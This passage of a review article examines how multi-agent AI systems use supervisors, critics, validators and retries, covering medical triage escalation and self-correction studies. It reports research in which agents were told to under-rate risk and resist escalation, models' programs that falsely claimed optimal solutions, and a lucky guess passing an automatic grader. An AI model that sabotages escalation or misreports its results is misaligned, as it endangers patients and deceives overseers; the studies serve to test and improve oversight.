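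The effect on recall can be large. Suppose tier 1 under-rates 50 dangerous cases but flags 20 of them, perhaps because they are complex. If tier 2 accepts 85% of the flagged cases and corrects 80% of those it accepts, it repairs about 14 of the 50. The same reviewer would repair 40 if it read every case. A better tier 2 reviewer cannot close most of this gap, because 30 of the cases never reach it.

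### How often AI systems under-rate emergencies

Estimates vary widely with the system, the cases and the format of the answer.

| System | Emergencies tested | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Asthma and diabetic crisis, 64 responses | 51.6% |
| Six general models | One version of each of the same four case descriptions, 48 responses | 16.7% |
| OpenEvidence | Same benchmark as ChatGPT Health | 12.5% |
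| 15 general chatbots | Psychiatric emergencies, 415 responses | 5.5% |

The six models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at high reasoning settings. All eight of their errors came from one case, the asthma patient without test results. A physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed that this patient needed the emergency department, so even the 16.7% may be too high.

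OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-rated 25% of emergencies described by symptoms alone and none of those with test results, according to a result the psychiatric study cites for comparison. ChatGPT Health showed the opposite pattern for the diabetic crisis. It under-rated 5 of 16 cases with blood results and none of the 16 without them, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Its explanations described normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring, although other results in the same list met the criteria for an emergency. More evidence therefore does not guarantee that tier 1 will raise a flag.

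The 5.5% for psychiatric emergencies has a wide margin of error, from 1.8% to 15.9%. The figure rises to 8.1% for cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies. The chatbots often recognised severe deterioration but recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. A tier 1 agent could leave its flag at 0 for the same reason.

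Of the chatbots' 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-rate urgency the most. If tier 1 escalated every case it rated as risky, the higher tiers would receive many patients who could safely wait.

ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard that can help only if it triggers, a crisis message that can interrupt a conversation when a user describes suicidal thoughts. In the supplement's three scenarios with active suicidal thoughts and a specific method, the message appeared in 16 of 96 responses. All 16 came from one scenario without test results. When the researchers added vital signs and laboratory values to that scenario, the message never appeared. The message appeared slightly more often, in 23 of 96 responses, in the three less dangerous scenarios, which were classed as active thoughts without a method.

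### What the benchmarks measure

Kim and colleagues compare TAO with ten other methods on five benchmarks. Some of these methods use one model with different prompts, including one in which the model plays all three tiers. Others combine several agents through voting, debate or specialist roles. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | What it scores | One plain prompt | Best rival | TAO |
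|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Safe handling of unethical medical requests, out of 5 | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red Teaming | Appropriate replies to difficult clinical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a given ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful requests that use images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

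The paper describes the MedSafetyBench score as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is safer, but treats higher scores as better throughout. It has presumably reversed the scale.

TAO leads in every row, but mostly by small amounts. In four of the five rows, its margin of error overlaps with that of the best rival. On Medical Triage, TAO is clearly ahead of only one of the two methods tied for second place at 57.1%. The benchmark has 62 scenarios, so if each counts once, TAO's lead of 4.9 percentage points is about three scenarios. With o3, its lead on the same benchmark shrinks to 1.8 points, with 62.2% against 60.4% for a single model that reasons step by step from a few examples. TAO's largest lead is on Red Teaming with Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it scores 58.3% against 50.1% for debate. On MedSafetyBench, it scores below single-model methods with both Flash and o3.

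Medical Triage describes situations with scarce resources, and the model must choose the action that fits a principle such as fairness or risk aversion. Despite its name, the benchmark does not test whether a system recognises how urgently a patient needs care, and the other four benchmarks do not score urgency ratings either. The results therefore give little indication of how often TAO would rate a dangerous case as low risk, or whether its higher tiers would catch the mistake.

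The extra agents also make TAO slower and more expensive. On one Medical Triage example with Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO took 22.7 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for a single prompt. It cost about 21 times as much, though still less than a third of a US cent.

### Removing tiers, reordering models and adding saboteurs

To find out which tiers matter, Kim and colleagues removed agents from a team running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and measured its score on MedSafetyBench. Removing the three tier 1 agents lowered the score the most, removing tier 2 lowered it less, and removing the single tier 3 agent lowered it the least. They conclude that tier 1 is a critical first filter. But the tiers differ in size, so the order could just reflect how many agents the team lost.

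Two other tests better support that conclusion. Teams in which every agent had the tier 1 role scored higher than teams made up entirely of tier 2 or tier 3 agents, although the mixed team did best. The researchers also varied which tiers used stronger and weaker models, such as o1 and GPT-4o. Putting the strongest model in tier 1 worked almost as well as using it in every tier, while putting the weakest there was less safe.

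That result fits the escalation rule, because a strong model in tier 3 can help only if the agents below it recognise when to escalate a case. If a developer using TAO puts a cheap model first to save money and reserves the expensive one for difficult cases, the cheap model will decide which cases are difficult.

Conversation between agents raised the MedSafetyBench score slightly. The score was 4.81 with no conversation, 4.89 when agents could talk across tiers, 4.91 when they could talk within a tier, and 4.93 with both.

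In the test closest to the missing-flag problem, Kim and colleagues told some agents to favour low-risk ratings, justify doing too little and resist escalation unless absolutely necessary. TAO's safety score fell as the share of these agents grew, but it stayed above the scores of two rival systems, MedAgents and MDAgents. The one-flag rule may help here, because a single agent without these instructions can still request a review. It cannot help if every agent in tier 1 has the instructions, or if those without them all make the same mistake, because then no agent disagrees and requests a review.

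### The study with doctors

Six doctors each worked through 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision before seeing TAO's ratings, its path through the tiers and its recommendation, and could then comment on individual agents. TAO was right in 8 of the 20 cases (40%) alone and in 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own.

The feedback corrected 4 of TAO's 12 wrong answers and made none of its 8 correct answers wrong. The other 8 wrong answers stayed wrong even after doctors had reviewed them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that feedback helps, because if it were equally likely to help or harm, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

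The doctors agreed moderately about whether human oversight was necessary (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They barely agreed about whether the recommendation was appropriate (0.26) and did not agree at all about whether TAO had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). The question about oversight began with a statement that TAO had requested it. The doctors' answers can therefore reveal unnecessary requests, but not how often TAO failed to request oversight when it should have.

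### Other ways to call a supervisor

One alternative is to escalate a case when an agent's repeated answers disagree, so that no agent has to request escalation. Joshi and Rudow (2026), in *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, used this method to check 112 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. A GPT-5 agent labelled each reply one, three or five times. If most of the labels were "safe", the reply passed. Otherwise it went to agents for business risk or law, and to a person if they could not settle it.

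| Average per run of 112 replies | Single agent | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe replies passed as safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |

The chain saved people a lot of work. It may also have let through slightly more unsafe replies, though the error margins overlap. The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the counts imply that replies sent to a person were scored as wrong answers. With one label, about 17 of the 20 extra correct answers therefore come from asking people less often.

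With three or five labels, nearly all the unsafe replies that passed had received mixed votes. Joshi and Rudow suggest that a lower threshold, equivalent to two votes out of five, would have caught them, though they chose it after examining the errors. Disagreement can therefore reveal some doubts that a single flag would hide. It doesn't reveal an error when all the votes are the same, as the repeated psychiatric ratings usually were.

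In *A Multi-Assessment and Multi-Professional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) make the check compulsory by putting a verification stage between the initial and final risk ratings. Separate professional agents handle medical, ethical and legal risk. Compared with existing systems, performance scores rose by 0.25 for ethical risk and 0.10 for legal risk, but by only 0.07 for medical risk. The comparison covers the whole sequence, so it does not show how much of the gain came from verification.

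TAO could keep its escalation rule and add spot checks, in which a higher tier reads a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged. If 20 of 1,000 unflagged ratings were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about two of them. The checks would correct few errors directly, but over time they could be used to estimate how many dangerous cases tier 1 fails to flag, which Kim and colleagues do not report.

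## Checks by rules and tools, and second attempts under constraints

In TAO, a higher tier reads a case only if an agent below asks it to. Other systems run fixed checks on every answer, so a check can stop a faulty answer even when no agent has flagged it. Some checks are rules that an engineer wrote, such as a maximum size for a correction. Others use outside software to repeat a calculation. When an answer fails, the system returns it with an objection and often a constraint on the second attempt.

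### A critic for machined parts

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that advises engineers who mill titanium rotor blades. Finished blades differ slightly from their design because the tool wears, the metal bends and the machine strays from its path. MAKA estimates how much each cause contributes and recommends corrections. A central agent routes the question, an analysis agent runs calculations, and a knowledge agent looks up facts from four machining papers. A critic agent reviews the result before an engineer sees it.

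The critic makes four kinds of check:

- **Intent:** the answer addresses the engineer's question.
- **Calculation:** every number comes from an identified tool output.
- **Evidence:** every rule taken from the papers cites the entry that supports it.
- **Safety:** the recommendation is physically plausible and stays within limits, such as the largest permitted correction.

The calculation and evidence checks show where a claim came from, but not whether the analysis agent chose the right calculation. The critic may also score the answer's overall quality, but a high score cannot make up for a failed check.

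The critic can reach three verdicts. If it accepts, the recommendation goes to the engineer. If it asks for a revision, it chooses an agent and writes it a new instruction. If it escalates, the engineer receives the recommendation, the list of failed checks and the least extra information needed to settle the matter. A fixed budget limits the number of reviews per question. If the answer still fails when the budget runs out, the critic must escalate.

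MAKA also measures how much each spot varies across 16 finished blades, after allowing for gradual wear. This gives the critic a warning sign that does not depend on a model's stated confidence. Where the variation is large, the critic can call for a smaller correction or human judgment.

To test the critic, Hoang and colleagues removed some of the hints that tell the agents which tools a question needs. They ran 75 questions on each of six open models, including GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-VL-30b, with and without the critic. The critic raised the average score for tool choice from 0.29 to 0.67, where 1 means the agents used all the required tools and no others. In 61% of the runs with missing hints, the system left out at least one required tool without the critic but none with it.

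The fault the researchers planted, a missing tool, is easy to state as a rule. They did not measure whether the critic catches an implausible recommendation, how often it rejects a sound one or how often it escalates. The system without the critic also had no second attempt, so some of the gain may come from simply trying again.

A different kind of fault appears in one published reply, which describes its numbers wrongly. The user asks for corrections for "parts 4 to 16", meaning blades. The reply introduces its values as being for "inspection pairs 4–16", which are places on a blade, and then lists fifteen pairs starting with 2+17. The numbers may still be the ones the user wanted, and each could pass the calculation check.

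### Sending a fault to the agent that caused it

MAKA's critic chooses which agent should try again, whereas in *B2G-Agent* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) the choice depends on the type of fault. The system handles requests between electricity grid operators and building managers, such as cutting demand for two hours. A translator agent turns the request into an instruction for the building, an actor agent simulates the effects, and a reviewer checks both.

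The reviewer uses a language model to find misreadings, such as a reversed objective or the wrong building, and returns them to the translator. Ordinary programs check units, calculations and physical limits, and failures go back to the actor. If both checks fail, the translator revises its work first, since the actor would otherwise recalculate the wrong task. An uncertain result on a hard physical limit is also enough to send the task back.

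The reviewer stores each past failure with its trigger, a verified correction and a general rule, much as Reflexion stores its reflections. During the test, however, the researchers froze this memory. It held only failures they had produced beforehand by planting errors, so the results do not show whether the system learns from its own mistakes.

The test used 200 invented tasks, each run three times, with GPT-6 Luna in every role. B2G-Agent succeeded in 69.0% of runs, compared with 38.0% for a single agent with the same model, software and knowledge base. When the researchers kept the reviewer but stopped it from returning work, success fell from 53% to 33% on the subset of runs they used for this comparison. Letting the reviewer return work also raised average token use per task from about 35,000 to 85,000. Without structured planning, the share of valid plans fell from about 90% to 12%.

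This comparison also does not separate the effect of a useful objection from that of an extra try. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tried to repair them in several ways.

| Method | Tries allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the task with no feedback | 3 | 6.9% |
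| Ask the system to reflect on its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Add feedback from a separate critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the suspected fault, with a matching instruction | 1 | 20.2% |

General criticism did no better than another blind try. The targeted method did much better, but it determined both the place and the instruction, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

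### What fixed checks miss

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) counts the errors that an outside calculation catches in a commercial agent that edits spreadsheets. Dastidar heads Leni, the company that makes the agent, so this is a vendor's own evaluation. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.6 in its thinking mode. Opus writes formulas through a software library that cannot calculate them, so it may not notice a wrong result. LibreOffice, a free office program, recalculates the file, and a small specialised model checks whether the values fit the task. If they don't, Opus tries to correct the file, for at most two rounds.

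The system solved 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.25% for Opus alone on a public leaderboard. Better prompts and organisation had already brought the score to 89.75% before the recalculation loop added the last 1.5 points, or six tasks.

The small model flagged 8 of 40 wrong spreadsheets and none of the 357 correct ones, which gives 20% recall and 100% precision. Opus repaired six of the eight. The paper also reports that 26 tasks entered a second round, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags. When Opus checked its own work in a single trial run, it repaired only two spreadsheets.

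Dastidar has not yet classified the 32 missed errors. Recalculation alone cannot expose some likely kinds, such as a formula that adds up the wrong column. LibreOffice would add up that column correctly, but the total would still be wrong.

A program can also produce a good result while breaking the rules it was given. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models write programs for problems such as packing and scheduling. The models worked at medium reasoning effort and had to use a prescribed method. GPT-6 Astra then read each program to see whether it followed the rules. It rejected 108 attempts, of which 93 had produced valid solutions within 1% of the best known value. Checks on the output alone would have accepted all 93. In most rejected attempts, the program had reported its solution as optimal without proving it, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote nearly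 all of those programs.

Cui and colleagues' own example contains a problem that no check covered. A grid operator asks a building to cut 210 kW for two hours to relieve congestion, and the reviewer releases a final report showing no overloads and no loss of comfort. But the busiest line is at only 41.85% of its capacity before the cut and 40.78% after it, so there is no congestion to relieve. The reviewer checks whether the response is safe but has no rule for checking whether the request makes sense.

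### A validator that already knows the answer

*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to control the temperature of a simulated room. At each step the model writes out its reasoning and chooses strong heating, weak heating, strong cooling, weak cooling or no action.

A validator works out the correct action from an expert rule, which needs only a few temperature comparisons and the previous action. If the model's choice differs, a second agent writes a hint about the boundary or rule the model overlooked, without revealing the correct action. The model then tries again. If it reaches the retry limit, the system uses the rule's action.

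The model agreed with the rule in 91.5% of 15,000 steps after training, compared with 39.5% of 2,000 steps before. Both versions received hints, so the difference measures the effect of the training, not how much the loop helped.

Under the published algorithm, every action that reaches the heater matches the rule, so the 91.5% must count the model's answers before any substitution. In another test, the researchers renamed the actions. Agreement fell to 74.1%, but the room stayed in its target range 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's deviations from the rule still worked well. If the substitution was active in this test, a simpler explanation is that the rule was controlling the heater.

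In this set-up, the model's answer is unnecessary because the validator already has the action. The model takes 3.84 seconds on average to suggest one. Wang and colleagues want controllers that people can reconfigure in ordinary language, but someone would have to rewrite the validator's rule after each change. They plan to replace the rule with a predictive simulation. That would make more sense if the simulation could reject a harmful action without identifying the best one, just as a program can check a mathematical proof without being able to find one.

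### Constraints on the second attempt

When a check fails, the supervisor can restrict how the sub-agent tries again. For the chemical store beside the school, it could add any of these constraints:

| Kind of constraint | Example | How a sub-agent could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it must address | "Explain what the failed sprinklers mean for the school." | Mention the sprinklers and dismiss them |
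| A calculation it must run | "Calculate how far a solvent fire would endanger people." | Use convenient inputs |
| A ground it may not use | "Do not treat the accident-free years as proof of safety." | Find another weak reason |
| A required format | "For each hazard, state who is within reach." | Fill the fields with vague phrases |
| A floor on the rating | "Rate this site at least high." | Write "high" and change nothing else |

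If the supervisor requires the calculation, it gets information it did not have when it objected. A danger zone extending 90 metres would cover the playground 60 metres away, giving the sub-agent a reason to change its rating to "high". A zone extending 25 metres would give the sub-agent a reason to defend a lower rating.

With a floor, the sub-agent writes "high" in both cases. It may also rewrite its explanation to support the new rating, which can look like fresh reasoning even though the supervisor dictated the conclusion.

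A floor also makes every mistaken objection harmful. In the city's example, the ordinary loop repaired 24 ratings and damaged 19. If the supervisor instead raised all 135 flagged ratings to "high", and "high" was right for the 40 true flags, it would repair 40 and damage 95, lowering accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The floor could still be worthwhile if a missed danger did ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the floor would prevent a net 305 units, compared with 221 for the ordinary loop. But the supervisor would then be making the decision itself, so it could enter the rating without asking for a second attempt.

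A supervisor that excludes the accident record as a ground should check the new answer for it, because models can propose rejected options again even when the prompt lists them. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) examines why this happens. Its experiment separates a statement that an option has failed from an explicit order not to propose it, since a model may respond differently to each.

Specific objections can work very well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, when the judge named a fault in the method, the next revision succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. Some of these repairs may have been easy, though. The most common fault was an unproven claim that a solution was optimal, and the rules let a program correct this by calling the same solution "feasible", without finding a better one.

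### Revising the old answer or starting afresh

The supervisor must also decide whether to show the sub-agent its rejected answer. Seeing the answer lets the sub-agent keep the correct parts and work on a specific fault, but it may also lead the sub-agent to stick with a bad approach.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, which Watts and Sokol presented at a workshop in August 2026, describes a method called Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A generator writes an answer, and several checkers vote on it separately. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and the generator writes a new one without access to the old one. This repeats until an answer gets enough votes.

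The main test used one algebra problem and GPT-4o-mini, a model without a reasoning mode. At first, the model almost always found the correct answer, 7. A scripted user then insisted that the answer was 5, and the model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's pressure did not affect them. Individual checkers approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones.

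If *b* is the share of generated answers that are wrong, and *p* is the chance that an answer of each kind gets enough votes, then

**failure rate = b × p(wrong) / [b × p(wrong) + (1 − b) × p(correct)]**

With six checkers and three approvals needed, a wrong answer passes 10.6% of the time and a correct one 95%. The formula predicts that about 15% of approved answers will be wrong. In the experiment, 15.6% of 1,000 approved answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions and results fit three. By the same formula, requiring four would cut the failure rate to about 4%, at about nine times the cost of an unchecked answer.

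Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially as the amount of checking increases, provided that the answer most likely to be approved is a good one. This condition would fail for the chemical store if the checkers relied on the clean accident record as the sub-agent did. Adding checkers would then make the answer "low" more certain to pass.

Small models may do better by starting afresh, even when a useful objection is available. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder solved.

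| Model size | Fresh start | Revision with test results |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 81.0% |

The models wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when they saw their failed one, compared with 2% to 14% when they did not. Detailed test results helped no more than a bare notice that the program was wrong. Verma also shows that the choice of baseline matters, because revision appears to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but scores lower than a fresh start.

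The stronger models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did better with revision than with fresh starts. When they diagnosed the failure before revising the program, 66% of retries succeeded, compared with 39% of fresh starts. The advantage came mostly from cases where the judge had named a fault. Revision was much less effective when the models learned only that their solution was not good enough. With ten attempts, the difference was small, as ten of the 12 models solved every task with revision and nine did so with fresh starts.

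*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) describes a method that discards a rejected answer and has the model start over, using stored lessons from past mistakes. With a perfect checker, GPT-3.5 averaged 76.9% across nine tests with this method, compared with 70.7% when it revised its answers over three rounds.

Starting afresh is risky when the reviewer rejects good work. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Repeated tries can also produce a lucky guess. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the web pages it retrieved did not contain the data. Under two feedback methods, it answered that it could not tell. In the blind rerun, it guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the automatic grader accepted the answer.

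In the chemical store example, revision makes sense because the supervisor can point out that the sub-agent ignored the sprinklers. If the supervisor can only tell that the report seems wrong, it may be better to give the inspection file to a new sub-agent.

### When the rounds run out

Every loop needs a rule for answers that keep failing. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a method that checks each step of a model's reasoning. If all attempts at a step fail, the method keeps the one with the highest score. It also limits the total number of rejections, and once it reaches that limit, new steps pass automatically. A difficult problem can therefore reach the limit early, leaving its later steps unchecked.

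| System | Limit | If the answer still fails |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMARS | None in the published algorithm | The loop continues |
| MAKA | Fixed number of reviews | An engineer receives the case |
| Room controller | Fixed number of attempts | The rule's action replaces the model's |
| Spreadsheet agent | Two rounds | The agent delivers the file |
| Step-by-step checking | Attempts per step and total rejections | The best rejected step goes forward |
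| Repeated Checking with Regeneration | None | The loop continues |

A review loop with no limit on attempts can end by approving a wrong answer. In Watts and Sokol's algebra test, each wrong answer had a 10.6% chance of passing. If the generator had produced only wrong answers, one would have passed after about nine attempts on average, and the user would have seen an approved answer with no sign of the earlier rejections.

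Later retries also add little. In Verma's experiment, about half of the possible improvement came in the first two retries, and almost none was left by the seventh. This fits the chemical-store supervisor's limit of two retries before escalation. Whoever takes over the case should see the rejected ratings and the objections to each.

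## A model that reviews its own answer

The rules and software in the previous section give a reviewer information that the model did not have when it answered. In the simplest review loop, a model criticises its own answer and tries again without any such information. Most of today's loops descend from Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods published in March 2023 that differ in how the model learns that an answer has failed.

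### Self-Refine: criticise and rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model with three prompts:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The same model writes feedback that points to a specific passage and proposes a change.
3. The model rewrites the answer, with all earlier versions and feedback in view.

The model repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, stopping earlier if it has no further changes to suggest. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then notes in its feedback that this is slow, suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, and uses the formula in the next version.

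The researchers tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, none of which had a reasoning mode, on seven tasks. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to the originals in 74.6% of comparisons. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. In school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The difference comes from the feedback. In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, because a solution with one wrong step still reads like a good one, while a missing word in a sentence is much easier to spot. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five percentage points.

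The results also depended on how specific the feedback was. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none.

### Reflexion: store a lesson and start again

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do next. The agent then starts the task again with up to three of these lessons in its prompt.

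In one household task in a text game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. After this failed, the agent noted that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. Its second attempt succeeded. The diagnosis was partly wrong, because the order of the search had not caused the failure, but the note did record where the lamp was.

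The two methods relied on different signals of failure:

| Method and task | What signals failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, all seven tasks | The model's own feedback | Large gains in wording and style, almost none in mathematics |
| Reflexion, household tasks | The game reports success, and a fixed rule spots repeated or excessive actions | 130 of 134 tasks solved |
| Reflexion, questions answered from Wikipedia | A comparison with the correct answer | GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% |
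| Reflexion, Python programming | Running tests that the model wrote | GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91% on one benchmark and fell from 80% to 77% on another |

Like the room controller's validator, the Wikipedia version needs the correct answer in advance. The programming version does not, but it depends on the quality of the tests the model writes. On the benchmark where accuracy fell, about 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on the other benchmark.

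Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 30 unaided and 34 with the full method. With tests but no written lessons, it solved 30. With lessons but no tests, it solved only 26, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. These differences are only four problems each, but other researchers soon measured the same kind of drop below the unaided score on a larger scale.

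### What happens without the correct answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether such loops still help when nobody tells the model which answers are wrong. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

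| Model and test | First answer | With correct answers | Without, round 1 | Without, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, factual questions | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
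| GPT-4, factual questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

When the loop has access to the correct answers, it reviews only wrong answers. It therefore can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and any correction raises the score, even a lucky guess. The common-sense test is multiple choice with five options. After a wrong first choice, two different random guesses among the remaining four options would find the right one half the time, which would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual score of 89.7% is only slightly better, so it is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 understood its mistakes. GPT-4 did worse than such guessing would have.

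Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one than to fix a wrong one. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues also tried three different review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. The mildest prompt lowered GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics accuracy the least, from 91.5% to 91.0%, but none of the three raised either model's accuracy.

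They also found that a poor first prompt can make a review look useful. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised the score on the task with required words from 44.0% to 67.0%, but their feedback prompt explained the task more fully than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. For the chemical store, the city should therefore define "low" risk in the sub-agent's first instructions instead of waiting until the supervisor objects.

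### Finding an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model does not find the error, or because it finds the error but cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Annotators marked the first mistake in each chain. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location in only 52.87% of cases.

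To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once it was located, the researchers kept the steps before the marked mistake, had the model rewrite the mistaken step until it differed from the original, and then had it finish the puzzle. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong. Knowing the location of the mistake clearly helped, although most wrong answers stayed wrong.

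Even this help can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right. On the swapped objects, the method corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. By the condition in the first section, it raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of answers start out correct. The 6.7% figure is uncertain because there were only 45 right answers, three of which the method made wrong.

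When models reasoned about each step and judged it separately, they flagged more reasoning chains that contained no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment is another chance to raise a false objection. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) returned to the problem of locating mistakes, using students' solutions to math problems, and found that models struggled even when they could see a correct solution.

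Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work up to May 2024 and reached a similar view. Models could usually revise an answer when they had reliable feedback, and the weak point was producing that feedback. The survey found no fair test in which prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks. It did find three situations in which self-correction worked:

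- The answer is easy to check. In a list of politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately.
- An outside source gives reliable feedback, such as a program that runs the code.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

The chemical-store report fits the first situation fairly well if the supervisor checks each hazard separately, but poorly if the supervisor only asks whether the overall rating seems right.

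### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also fail to correct an error that it could recognise elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui then calculated

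**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)**

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

In a multi-agent system, a sub-agent's report reaches the supervisor as outside text. Tsui suggests that this may partly remove the blind spot, even if both agents run on the same model. However, the 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models saw real errors of their own presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If those rates held for the city's 50 wrong ratings, presenting the ratings as someone else's would expose between two and five of the errors.

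Training seems to be the cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, in collections of training examples. In the usual collections for chat models, the typical example had none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

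Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in the two versions. Shifting the activity for the model's own error towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own mistakes. This suggests that the speaker's role itself affects whether a model corrects an error. "Wait" barely changed the same pattern, so it seems to work differently.

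### Training and reasoning models

Developers can train a model to correct itself instead of prompting it to. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and others did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Song cites that work in *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) as evidence that prompting alone is not enough.

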